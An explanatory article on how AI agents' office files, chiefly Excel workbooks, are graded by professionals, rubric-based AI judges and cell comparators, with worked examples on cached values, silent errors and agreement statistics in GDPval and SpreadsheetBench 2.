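# Grading office files made by AI agents: professionals, rubric judges and automated checks

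## Office files, silent errors and three ways of grading

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Agents now do ordinary office work, producing files such as budget workbooks, market reports and slide decks. Whatever an agent hands over at the end of a job is its deliverable. A firm needs to judge whether a deliverable is good before sending it to a client, and a developer needs thousands of such judgments to compare models.

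Professionals can grade the files by opening them and judging them as they would a colleague's work. An AI model can grade them against a written list of criteria. A program can check them against fixed rules or compare them with a correct copy that an expert made.

A workbook is harder to grade than a sum because it has no single answer to match. The average task in *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a set of 321 business spreadsheet tasks, spans about 12 worksheets and calls for changes to nearly 600 cells. Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *RubricCraft*, a Microsoft study of how to write grading criteria, that one wrong cell reference can spread errors across sheets, or a second mistake can cancel it so that the totals still come out right. Workbooks are also hard to grade by eye, because a cell can display something different from what it contains.

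### What a workbook file stores

An Excel .xlsx workbook is a zip archive of text files, including one for each worksheet. Each worksheet's file has a record for every filled cell. According to the copy of the file-format standard in docx4java's *c (Cell)*, the record holds the cell's location, value and data type, any formula, and an index number for its formatting.

In an example from Microsoft's *Working with Formulas*, cells A1 to A5 hold the numbers 1 to 5, and cell A6 holds both the formula SUM(A1:A5) and the number 15. The 15 is the cached value, the result from the last time a program calculated the formula. Excel keeps it so that a large workbook can open without recalculating everything. The format allows a file to leave out the cached value, in which case the program that opens the file must calculate the result.

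A cell with a formula that calculates 15 from A1 to A5 shows only the 15 on screen, so it looks the same as a cell where somebody typed 15. A number typed where a formula should calculate it is called a hardcoded value. The typed 15 stays the same even if A1 to A5 change.

Agents often build workbooks by writing code, and the common Python libraries write formulas without calculating them. openpyxl's *Simple Formualae* states that the library never evaluates a formula. XlsxWriter's *Working with Formulas* explains that the library stores 0 as the result of every formula and sets a flag that makes Excel recalculate when it opens the file. Excel therefore shows the right numbers, but a PDF converter or phone viewer that cannot calculate formulas shows zeros.

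Verma (2017) asked an online forum about this problem in openpyxl. After Verma changed a cell and saved the workbook, Python returned "None" instead of a formula's result. The reply was that an application such as Excel has to process the file before the results exist.

An out-of-date result is harder to notice than a missing one. *Formula Evaluation*, part of the manual for the Java library Apache POI, gives an example in which A1 and B1 each hold 1, and C1 adds them and shows 2. A program then changes A1 to 2 and saves the file. Someone who opens it in Excel still sees 2 in C1 instead of 3 until something triggers a recalculation.

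This matters for grading because a program may read different contents from a workbook than a person sees. According to openpyxl's *Simple usage*, a checker must choose in advance whether to read a cell's formula or its stored result. The agents that Hasanbeig and colleagues tested had saved their workbooks without computed values, so the researchers recalculated copies in Excel before grading.

### Silent errors

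Some faults in a workbook display an error code, such as #REF! when a formula refers to a deleted cell or #DIV/0! when it divides by zero. A silent error produces no error message and leaves the file looking finished. The debugging tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2* include both formulas that display error codes and silent errors, such as totals that count the same values twice, amounts with the wrong sign and figures in mismatched units.

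A file can contain a silent error even when the number it gives is correct. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of financial modelling tasks, describes an agent that had to calculate earnings over the last twelve months and chose a range of quarters that was off by one. The quarterly figures were so close together that the result still matched the expected answer. With new data in those quarters, the result could have been wrong.

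*Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) counted the errors that a basic check missed in factory simulations built by AI agents. The agents made 243 attempts, and the first check tested only whether each model could be built and run. Thirty models passed it but gave wrong answers. Half of these had the same mistake: the agent had stopped two work stations for the operator's break but not the operator, so the break counted as working time and the operator appeared to be busy 94% of the time instead of 88%. When 45 defects were planted in correct models, the build-and-run check rejected only four. Eight further checks on how the models behaved flagged 16 of the 30 silent errors. Factory simulations differ from office files, but the build-and-run check is similar to seeing whether a workbook opens without an error message, which is the first thing anyone notices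 about it.

Whether an error counts as silent depends on which check it got past. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing coding agents, classed its planted bugs as silent if they passed the automated checks and blatant if they failed. The silent bugs included a billing function that ignored refunds, while a version that returned an empty result was blatant. *RITE* (2026) uses "silent" more narrowly, for an intermediate value that is wrong but valid in form.

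### Professionals, rubric judges and automated checks

A professional grader reads the files alongside the brief. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), for instance, had people from the relevant occupation rank unlabelled deliverables made for the same request. In a pairwise comparison, the grader chooses the better of two deliverables or calls a tie. Professionals can consider things that nobody wrote down, such as whether a manager in a hurry could find the key assumption. But a worksheet normally shows values and formatting, so to check the formulas they have to click into cells, of which a large model has thousands.

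A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with a weight for each, and a rubric judge is an AI model that decides whether a deliverable meets each criterion. An expert or another model may write the rubric. The material given to the judge matters as much as the rubric's wording. The MBABench judge, for example, receives structured extracts from the agent's workbook and from a correct one. A file-inspecting judge can open the files, read the formulas and run code on them.

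*DUET* (2026) prints the instructions for one file-inspecting judge. Before looking at the agent's output, the judge uses the request and the original workbook to work out what a correct result must contain. It then runs code to compare the output workbook with the input cell by cell, and takes screenshots to check charts and colours. It is told not to rely on the agent's own summary of the work. It gives a score from 0 to 10 and a written critique supported by evidence. This judge draws up new criteria for every task, whereas a judge with a fixed rubric applies the same list to every attempt.

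Automated checks are ordinary programs. The most common kind for workbooks is the cell comparator, which compares the cells of a submitted workbook with those of a reference workbook, the correct version that an expert made. Many papers call the reference workbook the golden workbook or golden solution. The accuracy score in *SpreadsheetBench 2* counts a submission as correct only if every cell matches, including cells the agent had no reason to change.

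Other checks need no reference copy. *Agent-R$^2$* (2026) searches deliverables for leftover placeholders such as "TBD" or "lorem", and calculates what share of the distinct numbers in a deliverable also appear in the prompt or the attached files. A low share may mean that the agent invented figures, but it may equally result from arithmetic, since a correctly calculated total need not appear in the source files.

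### One task, three attempts

Hasanbeig and colleagues compare these graders using an invented example. A user asks an agent to add row totals to the Q3 sheet of a small sales workbook, in a new column headed Total, and to leave every other sheet alone. A reasonable rubric might list three criteria: the new column is there under the right heading, each total is the sum of the months in its row, and no other sheet has changed.

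Of the three attempts that come back, one puts a formula such as =SUM(B2:D2) in each row. Another calculates the same totals but pastes them in as constants. The third writes the formulas correctly but also restyles a header on a sheet it should have left alone.

The difference between a formula and a constant appears only when somebody edits the workbook. Suppose a row holds monthly figures of 100, 120 and 130, which total 350, and the user later corrects the last figure to 150. A formula updates the total to 370, but a pasted constant stays at 350, and nothing on the screen marks it as wrong.

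Hasanbeig and colleagues work out the verdicts under the rubric. The other rows of the table follow from what each grader reads.

| Grader | Live formulas | Pasted constants | Formulas and a restyled header |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value check: compares results with a reference workbook | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Formula check: compares formulas with a reference workbook | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Judge with the three-criterion rubric | Pass | Pass | Depends on the judge |
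| Person looking at the Q3 sheet on screen | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Only the formula check fails the pasted constants. But a program that compares the text of formulas would also fail =B2+C2+D2, even though it gives the same total as =SUM(B2:D2). Neither program in the table checks formatting, so neither catches the restyled header.

The results in the value check's row hold only if someone has recalculated the files. If the agent wrote its formulas with openpyxl and nobody recalculated the workbook in Excel, the formula cells have no stored results. The value check then fails both attempts that used formulas and passes the one with pasted constants, wrongly ranking it first.

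The rubric has two faults. No criterion covers whether the totals still update when the data changes, so attempts that differ in a way the user would care about get the same grade. The third criterion doesn't say whether restyling a header counts as changing a sheet, so one judge may pass the attempt and another fail it. Hasanbeig and colleagues call these faults incompleteness and non-checkability. Both are easy to fix, the first by adding a criterion that requires formulas and the second by adding a few words on formatting. They are much harder to spot beforehand, because the rubric looks complete until somebody checks it against attempts that differ.

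A grader at the screen could do better than the table suggests. Clicking on any total shows whether it comes from a formula. Noticing the restyled header takes more effort, because the grader has to open the other sheet and compare it with the original file.

### Agreement and its limits

Studies usually test a grader by comparing its verdicts with those of experts. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict. (Some studies add partial credit for near agreement, for example when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner.)

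The agreement rate can flatter a grader. If nearly all the files are good, a judge that passes everything will agree with the experts nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance, given how often each of them passes a file. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* gives the formula, which in words is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

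A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In the made-up figures below, an expert and a judge both grade two batches of 100 workbooks.

| | Batch with many bad files | Batch with few bad files |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 40 | 80 |
| Both fail | 40 | 0 |
| Expert passes, judge fails | 10 | 10 |
| Expert fails, judge passes | 10 | 10 |
| Agreement rate | 80% | 80% |
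| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

In the batch with many bad files, the judge and the expert each pass half the workbooks. By chance alone, they would both pass 25% and both fail 25%, so they would agree on 50%. They actually agree on 80%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50, or 0.60. In the other batch, each passes 90% of the workbooks, and they never fail the same one. They again agree on 80%, but chance agreement is now 81% plus 1%, or 82%, so kappa falls just below zero, to about −0.11.

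Real data can be just as lopsided. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to extracts from medical records. They agreed 97% of the time on one item, but a version of kappa for more than two raters was only 0.027 because nearly all the answers were the same. Papers often label a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 moderate and one between 0.61 and 0.80 substantial, but these cut-offs are little more than convention.

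Neither number shows whether a grader tends to pass bad files (missed errors) or fail sound ones (false alarms). If the expert's verdicts in the table are correct, the judge missed 10 of the 50 bad workbooks in one batch and all 10 bad workbooks in the other, though the agreement rate was 80% in both. Which mistake is worse depends on the use. A missed error may reach a client, while a false alarm wastes the time of whoever has to recheck a sound file.

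Papers on this topic use "false positive" in opposite senses. It means a false alarm when the positive result is finding an error, and a missed error when the positive result is a pass. Hasanbeig and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by writing "false-pass" and "false-fail".

Agreeing with experts doesn't make a grade correct. If a professional glances at the three Total-column files and passes them all, a judge that also passes them agrees with the professional every time, but both have missed the pasted constants. Experts also make the reference workbooks, so those can be wrong too. Hasanbeig and colleagues report that AI reviewers audited 19 *SpreadsheetBench 2* tasks whose rubrics had changed after a comparison of three models' attempts, and judged the reference workbook wrong on 11. The comparison had flagged those tasks as suspicious, so the share of wrong workbooks across the whole benchmark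 is probably lower.

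## Professionals comparing files side by side in GDPval

GDPval is a set of 1,320 work tasks that OpenAI uses to compare AI models with experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including accountants, lawyers, nurses and film editors. Each task consists of a request, often with attached files, and the deliverable a professional made for it. Expert graders put the model's files beside the professional's and decide, without an answer key, which better fulfil the request. Their grades cover 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and OpenAI has published the requests and attachments for those.

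### How the experts graded

Patwardhan and colleagues recruited additional professionals from each occupation as graders. All had at least four years of full-time experience in the job, and OpenAI screened them with an interview and a questionnaire about the occupation. Each grader received the request, the attached files and two or more unlabeled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained the ranking in writing. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), graders rated the model's deliverable as better than, as good as, or worse than the professional's.

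Four of the seven models tested were OpenAI's own (GPT-5, GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini), and the others were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Each model attempted every task three times, and three people graded each attempt, so each model received nine verdicts per task and 1,980 in total. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

The researchers did not tell graders which deliverable came from a model, and they removed model names from the filenames. They did not change style or content, which could still reveal the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Many of GPT-5's PDFs also contained stray black squares, which graders might well recognise after seeing a few. Patwardhan and colleagues accept that some graders may have worked out where a file came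 from. Asking graders to guess each file's source would show how often they could identify it. Without that test, it is hard to say whether any feelings about AI affected the verdicts, or in which direction.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its deliverables graded better than or as good as the professional's. GPT-5 reached 39.0% and GPT-4o 12.5%.

### What 71% agreement means

To measure how far graders agree, Patwardhan and colleagues turn each verdict into a number: 1 if the grader prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader prefers the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. If one grader's number is H and the other's is A, then

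agreement = 1 − |H − A|

and the agreement rate is the mean of this over all comparisons. With three experts there are three pairs to average, as in these made-up cases.

| Verdicts of three experts | Scores | Agreement of the three pairs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prefer the professional's file | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 100% |
| Two prefer the professional's, one calls a tie | 0, 0, 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 67% |
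| Two prefer the professional's, one the model's | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 33% |
| One of each | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 33% |

Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time on this measure. OpenAI also built an automated grader, an AI model that compares the same pairs of files, and it agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time.

OpenAI's grader scores five points below the experts' 70.8%, but an automated grader could score higher than the experts do. In the third row of the table, the experts agree with each other only 33% of the time, while a program that sides with the majority agrees with two of the three, or 67%. Leaving ties aside, a program that always gave the verdict most experts would give should agree with a randomly chosen expert between 71% and 82% of the time, depending on whether the disagreement is concentrated in a few comparisons or spread over all of them. OpenAI's grader may therefore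 be 5 to 17 points below the highest possible score.

A grader can score at least 50% without opening any files. If it always answers "tie", it gets half a point when the expert has a preference and a full point when the expert calls a tie, so its agreement rate is 50% plus half the share of ties. If it always answers "the professional's is better", its agreement rate is the share of comparisons the professional wins plus half the share of ties.

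The UK AI Security Institute quotes an entry for GPT-5 on OpenAI's leaderboard in which the model won 31.9% of comparisons and won or tied 34.6%. It therefore tied 2.7% and lost 65.4% to the professional. On this entry, a grader that always answered "tie" would score about 51%, and one that always chose the professional would score about 67%.

The same calculation applies to the other models whose win rates Patwardhan and colleagues report. The last column of the table shows how often two graders would be expected to agree if each picked at random, choosing the model's file as often as the experts did.

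| Model | Rate at which experts favoured the model | Always choosing the professional | Two graders picking at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 87.5% | 78% |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 70.9% | 59% |
| o3 | 35.2% | 64.8% | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 61.0% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50% |

(The table ignores ties. If the other models tied as rarely as GPT-5 did, including them would move the third column by little more than a point.)

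A grader that always chose the professional's file would average 67% agreement across these five models, slightly above the automated grader's 65.7%. The comparison is rough because the automated grader's average also covers Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 and leaves out some tasks. A grader that always chose the professional would also be useless, since it would give every model a score of zero. An agreement rate of about 65% is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a grader has looked at the files.

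Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the less capable models, both between experts and between experts and the automated grader. They explain that weaker models' files are easier to tell from a professional's and less likely to win. Agreement is higher partly because bad files are easy to reject, and partly because graders who nearly always give the same answer will nearly always agree. Two people picking at random, but choosing each model as often as it actually won, would agree 78% of the time on GPT-4o and 50% on Claude Opus 4.1. Agreement should therefore fall as models approach the professionals' standard, even if the graders are just as careful, and rise again once models win most comparisons. The 70.8% agreement rate was measured on 2025 models and may not hold for current ones.

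A chance-corrected figure such as Cohen's kappa would be more useful. Patwardhan and colleagues regard such statistics as less suitable here because their verdicts fall on an ordered scale with a tie in the middle, but weighted kappa handles ordered scales, and with so few ties the weighting makes little difference. Experts favoured the five models in the table 33% of the time on average, which implies chance agreement of about 56%. The experts' 70.8% then corresponds to a kappa of about 0.34, below the range that papers usually call moderate. The automated grader's kappa would be about 0.22 if it favoured the models as often as the experts did.

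OpenAI also had other experts review the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the professional's. In 23% of these ratings, the new expert thought the model's deliverable was better. In about 29%, the expert rated it bad or catastrophic, and in most of the rest, acceptable but weaker than the professional's. One expert's rejection is therefore fairly weak evidence that a file is unusable. Two experts can also disagree without either being wrong, if one cares more about a complete analysis and the other about a document the client can read quickly.

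### OpenAI's automated grader

The automated grader, based on GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, receives the request, the attached files, both deliverables and a rubric. It picks the better deliverable but doesn't list which criteria each one met. It runs in a container with Python, so it can open the files and analyse them with code. People trained in rubric writing drafted the rubrics, and another expert from the task writer's occupation reviewed them. The researchers then used a model to refine the wording, and an expert rubric writer checked every revision.

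The automated grader agreed with the experts less often on deliverables from capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that models often favour their own responses. Good deliverables may also be harder to tell from a professional's, whichever model made them. But the strongest model was Claude Opus 4.1, and the grader's agreement with the experts came closest to the experts' agreement with each other on models from companies other than OpenAI, which suggests that difficulty is not the whole explanation. A low agreement rate doesn't show whether the grader favoured GPT-5 or was too hard on it, since either error would lower agreement.

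The researchers marked 12 of the 220 public tasks as ungradable. The grader has no internet access, so it cannot grade tasks that require it, such as finding and downloading music. It can run only Python, which ruled out three software tasks that needed other languages. It also has limited ability to transcribe speech and processes other sounds poorly.

Fonts can cause a less obvious problem in tasks the grader does accept. The container substitutes similar fonts for common ones, such as Liberation Sans for Arial, but some professionals' files used fonts it lacked and looked different than on a normal computer. A slide whose text fits in PowerPoint may overflow in the grader's copy. This would put the professional at a disadvantage, because the agents built their files in a similar container with the same software packages.

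OpenAI calls the grader "not yet as reliable as expert graders" and doesn't use it to replace them. The company does not appear to have revised the grader since. The version of the paper published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, repeats the agreement figures from October 2025, and Patwardhan and colleagues still offer the public grading service in their conference slides.

### Why the experts rejected files

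The experts' written justifications partly show what they were looking at. Patwardhan and colleagues read them, found that most complaints concerned instructions, facts or formatting, and had a model sort them into narrower types. The figures below are percentages of all 1,980 comparisons for each model.

| Complaint | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 (high effort) | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
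| Factual errors | 2.7% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| Requested deliverable missing | 1.8% | 7.8% | 1.4% | 6.0% |
| Required content missing | 3.8% | 8.2% | 5.4% | 8.2% |
| Required visuals missing | 2.4% | 3.2% | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| Wrong format | 0.6% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 4.9% |

The last four rows, all failures to follow instructions, add up to about 9% for Claude, 10% for GPT-5 and 23% for both Gemini and Grok. For every model, formatting complaints ranked second and factual errors ranked last.

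The low figures for factual errors may mean that the models seldom got facts and calculations wrong, or that the graders seldom noticed when they did. A missing file is obvious as soon as the grader opens the folder, but a total that leaves out one row looks like any other total. The graders' justifications can't show which explanation is right, because graders could only write about the errors they saw.

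Most losses also lack a specific explanation. Claude Opus 4.1 lost 52% of its comparisons, but the complaints in all three groups together cover only 15%. In the paper's first version, Patwardhan and colleagues say they left the label blank when the reason was unclear. Many graders may have found the professional's work stronger overall. The sorting isn't very reliable either. The first version attributes GPT-5's losses mainly to formatting, but in the later version's figures, instruction failures are much more common than formatting problems.

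For a workbook, the main difficulty is that a preference doesn't record what the grader checked. Suppose the row totals in the sales workbook from the previous section are live formulas in the professional's file and pasted constants in the model's, which has a neater layout. A grader who clicks on the totals may well choose the professional's file, and one who looks only at the sheet may choose the model's. Both verdicts count equally in the average. A written justification might mention the formulas, but if it doesn't, nobody can tell whether the grader found them correct or never looked.

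A tie is also ambiguous, because both files may be right or both may contain a mistake the grader missed. A win means only that the grader judged the model's file better than one professional's, which may itself have faults.

Appearance seems to affect the verdicts. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on layout and led the other models on every file type except plain text. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) notes that PDF, Excel and "other" formats make up more than 80% of the deliverables, which helps explain Claude's high overall score despite its much weaker results on plain text. But plain-text tasks come from different occupations, so formatting may not account for the whole difference.

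Patwardhan and colleagues ran a more direct test by giving GPT-5 a long prompt about checking its work. Its win rate with human graders rose by five percentage points. The prompt includes five compulsory checks before submission: convert the files to images, inspect the images, run programs to detect layout faults, compare the result with the instructions, and make sure the right files open properly. None requires recalculating a figure or looking at a formula. Some of the gain could have come from following instructions better, but little of it probably came from better spreadsheet logic.

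### Later model graders for the same tasks

Other groups have since graded the public tasks with AI models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran GPT-5 at low reasoning effort and had OpenAI's automated grader grade each submission three times. GPT-5 scored 47.3%, plus or minus 6.2 points. On OpenAI's leaderboard it scored 34.6%, even with ties counted as wins. The leaderboard figure presumably comes from expert graders, GDPval's main method. If so, GPT-5 at low effort scored almost as well with the automated grader as Claude Opus 4.1, the experts' favorite model, did with the experts.

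This fits the suspicion that the grader favours OpenAI's own models, but it doesn't prove it. The Institute's version gave GPT-5 a command line and Python in place of OpenAI's code interpreter, so the files differed from those the experts saw. The service also returned grades for 219 of the 220 tasks, which must include at least 11 of the 12 that the researchers had marked as ungradable. Those 12 tasks could change the score by at most 5.5 points, which is less than the whole gap. A fair test would have experts and the automated grader judge the same files from several companies' models, then check whether the grader scored OpenAI's files higher than the experts did.

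Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, runs a version called GDPval-AA, which compares models' submissions with each other instead of with a professional's deliverable. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an early version used a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro. The current version, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, draws one judge for each comparison from a panel of three: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. The submissions appear in random order as A and B, so that a judge that tends to prefer the first file doesn't favour any particular model.

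A statistical model uses the results to calculate a rating for each AI model, similar to a chess player's Elo rating. A tie counts as half a win for each side. The calculation accounts for differences in the judges' reliability, which it estimates from past GDPval-AA judgments. A judge can therefore count as reliable because it agrees with other AI judges, even if professionals would not. The method page gives no figure for GDPval-AA's agreement with professionals.

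In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error are around 25 points, so the order of these models could easily be due to chance. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 10 points means winning about 51% of comparisons. The margins reflect the limited number of comparisons and don't account for any bias shared by all three judges, such as favoring long reports.

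A mixed panel reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it, because a GPT judge still decides roughly a third of a GPT model's comparisons. Artificial Analysis found that its judges for a separate benchmark of legal work showed little bias towards models from their own family, but those judges were newer models grading against a rubric.

The input format also limits what the judges can notice. GDPval-AA converts documents and workbooks into text and images for the judge's prompt, so the judge cannot click on a cell or recalculate a sheet. Artificial Analysis doesn't specify whether the text taken from a workbook includes formulas or only their cached values. If it includes only cached values, the judge could not distinguish pasted constants from live formulas.

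Artificial Analysis dropped GDPval-AA from its main index of AI capability with version 5.0. The index now includes AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks from simulated business projects, which scores separately what a GDPval verdict combines. Judges mark each submission pass or fail on a list of criteria, and separate comparisons decide which submission has the better analysis and which looks more professional. A well-presented file with a weak analysis can therefore win the comparison on appearance and lose the one on analysis. However, the judge marking the criteria does not get the source files, so it cannot check figures against them.

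*DUET*, a Microsoft project in which an agent and its grader improve together, tested its grader on the 60 GDPval tasks whose professional deliverable includes an Excel workbook. The grader was Claude Opus 4.8, which started with no special instructions. In alternating rounds, another agent studied the grader's reports and the files, then revised the grader's instructions without seeing any correct answers. The project used a separate set of labelled examples to choose the best version.

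The researchers generated several deliverables per task and kept pairs where the benchmark's own model grader reliably preferred one. They favoured difficult pairs in which superficial features made the worse deliverable look better. The new grader scored each deliverable separately and counted as agreeing when it gave the preferred one the higher score. Agreement rose from 68.4% to 78.5%, although the result varied by about six points between training runs. Because every pair has a preferred deliverable, a grader that always called a tie would score 50%, which makes 78.5% more informative than a similar rate on GDPval's original comparisons.

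The gain is only in agreement with another AI model, a limitation the researchers acknowledge and attribute to the cost of human evaluation. If that model agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, as OpenAI's grader does, the new grader's agreement with experts on the same pairs could range from 44% to 87%, ignoring ties. It would be about 59% if the new grader were equally likely to disagree with the model whether or not the model agreed with experts.

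The researchers also tried the method on SpreadsheetBench, a set of workbook-editing tasks where a cell comparator decides whether the result is correct. They paired a workbook that passed with one that failed, and agreement rose only from 71.9% to 72.8%. They suggest that the initial grader could already recognise such coarse differences. But a grader that reliably told correct workbooks from incorrect ones would have scored close to 100%, and this one missed more than a quarter of the available credit.

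## Cell comparison against rubric grading on SpreadsheetBench 2

*SpreadsheetBench 2* grades 297 of its 321 tasks with a cell comparator. In these tasks an agent completes a financial model, fills in a template or fixes errors in a workbook. The other 24 tasks require charts, which an AI model grades from an image. Hasanbeig and colleagues ran the comparator on 777 workbooks from three AI models, then had a rubric judge grade the same files. The comparator failed many workbooks that were almost entirely right, while the judge passed many in which more than a fifth of the required changes were wrong.

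### How the comparator decides

The comparator needs three workbooks: the original that the agent received, the agent's submission and the reference workbook. It works in four steps.

1. Find the parts of the workbook that the task's record lists as the answer.
2. Compare the original with the reference in those parts. Cells that differ are target cells, which the agent had to change. Cells that are the same in both are preserved cells, which the agent had to leave alone.
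3. Compare the submission with the reference, cell by cell.
4. Calculate two scores. Modification is the share of target cells that match the reference. Accuracy is 1 if every target cell and every preserved cell matches, and 0 otherwise.

The limit in step 1 comes from *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026), a study of self-improving agents that describes the scoring rules it used. Neither the benchmark's own paper nor the project's website, *SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues), mentions this limit.

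An agent that gets 199 of 200 target cells right scores 99.5% on Modification and zero on Accuracy. In the benchmark's first results, Claude Opus 4.6 got about 90% of the target cells right in the average financial-modelling task but completed only 34% of those tasks. On debugging tasks, the figures were 50% and 12%.

The share of matching cells is also a poor guide to how many mistakes an agent made, because one wrong formula can fill a whole row. In a model of Procter & Gamble, Claude Opus 4.6 had to calculate the debt-to-equity ratio for every period. It counted short-term and long-term borrowings as debt, while the reference counted only long-term borrowings, so one cell held 0.4591 instead of 0.2265. The agent still matched 88% of the target cells in the task. The comparator accepts only the reference's definition, but a professional might have accepted the agent's, because analysts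 define this ratio in several ways and a neighbouring formula in the same workbook counted both kinds of borrowing.

According to *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills*, the comparator treats two numbers as matching if the relative error is at most 1%, or, when either number is zero, if they differ by at most 0.01. This allows for rounding differences, but it can also let a small mistake pass. If an agent counts an $80 cost twice in a total that should be $10,000, the result is only 0.8% too high and still matches.

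Other comparators use different tolerances. The one in *SheetAlign* (2026), a project that trains spreadsheet agents, rounds numbers to two decimal places before comparing them. Growth rates of 0.053 and 0.048 therefore match, because both round to 0.05, even though they differ by about 10%. Totals of 10,000.00 and 10,000.05 don't match, though the difference hardly matters. The 1% rule gives the opposite result in both cases.

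Hasanbeig and colleagues used 259 tasks. The comparator compares values on 242 of them, formulas on nine and font colours on eight.

In value mode, any formula that gives the right number matches, and so does a pasted constant, as with the totals in the invented sales workbook. Formula mode compares the text of the formulas, ignoring case and the dollar signs that keep a reference fixed when a formula is copied to another cell. This is a weakness because the benchmark's ten types of planted error include misplaced dollar signs, and formula mode can't show whether an agent has put them back. A formula without its dollar signs can give the right result in its original cell and go wrong only when copied.

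Many financial modellers use font colours to show what a cell contains. In one debugging task, blue marks typed inputs, black marks formulas and green marks links to other sheets, and the agent has to correct the cells that break this convention. Claude Opus 4.6 left most of those colours unchanged. In one cell that only needed a blue font, it changed the value from −0.3 to 0.3. It scored zero on the target cells for the colours it failed to fix, not for changing the value. If the comparator checks only colour in this mode, an agent that turned the cell blue and also changed its value would pass.

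### Three graders on the same workbooks

GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 each attempted the same 259 tasks (80 on debugging, 89 on financial modelling and 90 on templates). Hasanbeig and colleagues froze the resulting 777 files before grading so that every grader saw the same versions.

The researchers ran the benchmark's comparator through a wrapper, their own script that turns its cell counts into a pass or a fail. A workbook passes if every target cell and at least 99.8% of the preserved cells match. The researchers added the 0.2% allowance themselves, and the benchmark's published rule has none. The median task has 142 target cells and 6,374 preserved cells, so a workbook of that size can pass with up to 12 changes to cells that the agent should have left alone. At least as many workbooks would have failed under the benchmark's stricter rule.

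A rubric judge graded the files twice, using a different rubric each time. For the plain rubric, GPT-5.6 Sol was given the request and a view of the original workbook and told to write a grading rubric. For the refined rubric, a model was given detailed guidance on writing rubrics and a list of the differences between the original and reference workbooks. The researchers then tried each refined rubric on an attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol. One AI agent looked for criteria that were missing, unfair or impossible to check, and another revised the rubric.

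The judge was GPT-5.6 Sol in both cases. It could inspect the workbooks, and it graded each one from 0 to 4. The researchers counted 3.5 or more as a pass and anything below 3 as a fail, so a grade in between was neither.

No professional graded the workbooks, so the researchers instead used the share of target cells that matched the reference workbooks, which they assumed experts had built and checked. They called a workbook wrong if under 80% of its target cells matched and near-complete if at least 95% did.

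| Mistake | Workbooks | Comparator | Plain rubric | Refined rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a wrong workbook | 312 | 0% | 42.6% | 29.5% |
| Failing a near-complete workbook | 331 | 42.6% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Failing a workbook that differs only in preserved cells | 37 | 100% | 8.1% | 2.7% |
| Failing a workbook that the comparator passes | 190 | 0% | 2.6% | 0% |

(The two figures of 42.6% are a coincidence. Both zeros for the comparator follow from the definitions, because its own cell counts decide which workbooks are wrong.)

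With the plain rubric, the judge passed 133 of the 312 wrong workbooks (42.6%). With the refined rubric, it passed 92 (29.5%). A refined rubric has about four to six criteria, so it checks only a few values in a task that may have hundreds of target cells. Counting a workbook as wrong only when under half of its target cells were correct lowered the rates to just 33.7% and 26.0%, so most of the missed errors were not borderline.

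The comparator failed 141 of the 331 near-complete workbooks (42.6%), but many of those failures may be deserved. Only 37 of them were due solely to preserved cells. The other 104 workbooks had at least one target cell that didn't match the reference. In a task with 142 target cells, a workbook can have seven wrong ones and still count as near-complete. If one of them is the company's valuation, a client would want the workbook to fail.

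The pass marks also account for much of the contrast. A judge can give a near-complete workbook 3.2 and still pass it, while the comparator can only pass or fail it. When the researchers counted only a perfect 4 as a pass, the gap was much smaller, with the refined rubric passing 63.4% of the near-complete workbooks and the comparator 57.4%. The refined rubric also passed only 9.0% of the wrong workbooks, compared with 12.8% for the plain rubric. A user who cares more about missed errors than false alarms could raise the pass mark to avoid most missed errors, but would then have to recheck over a third of the near-complete workbooks.

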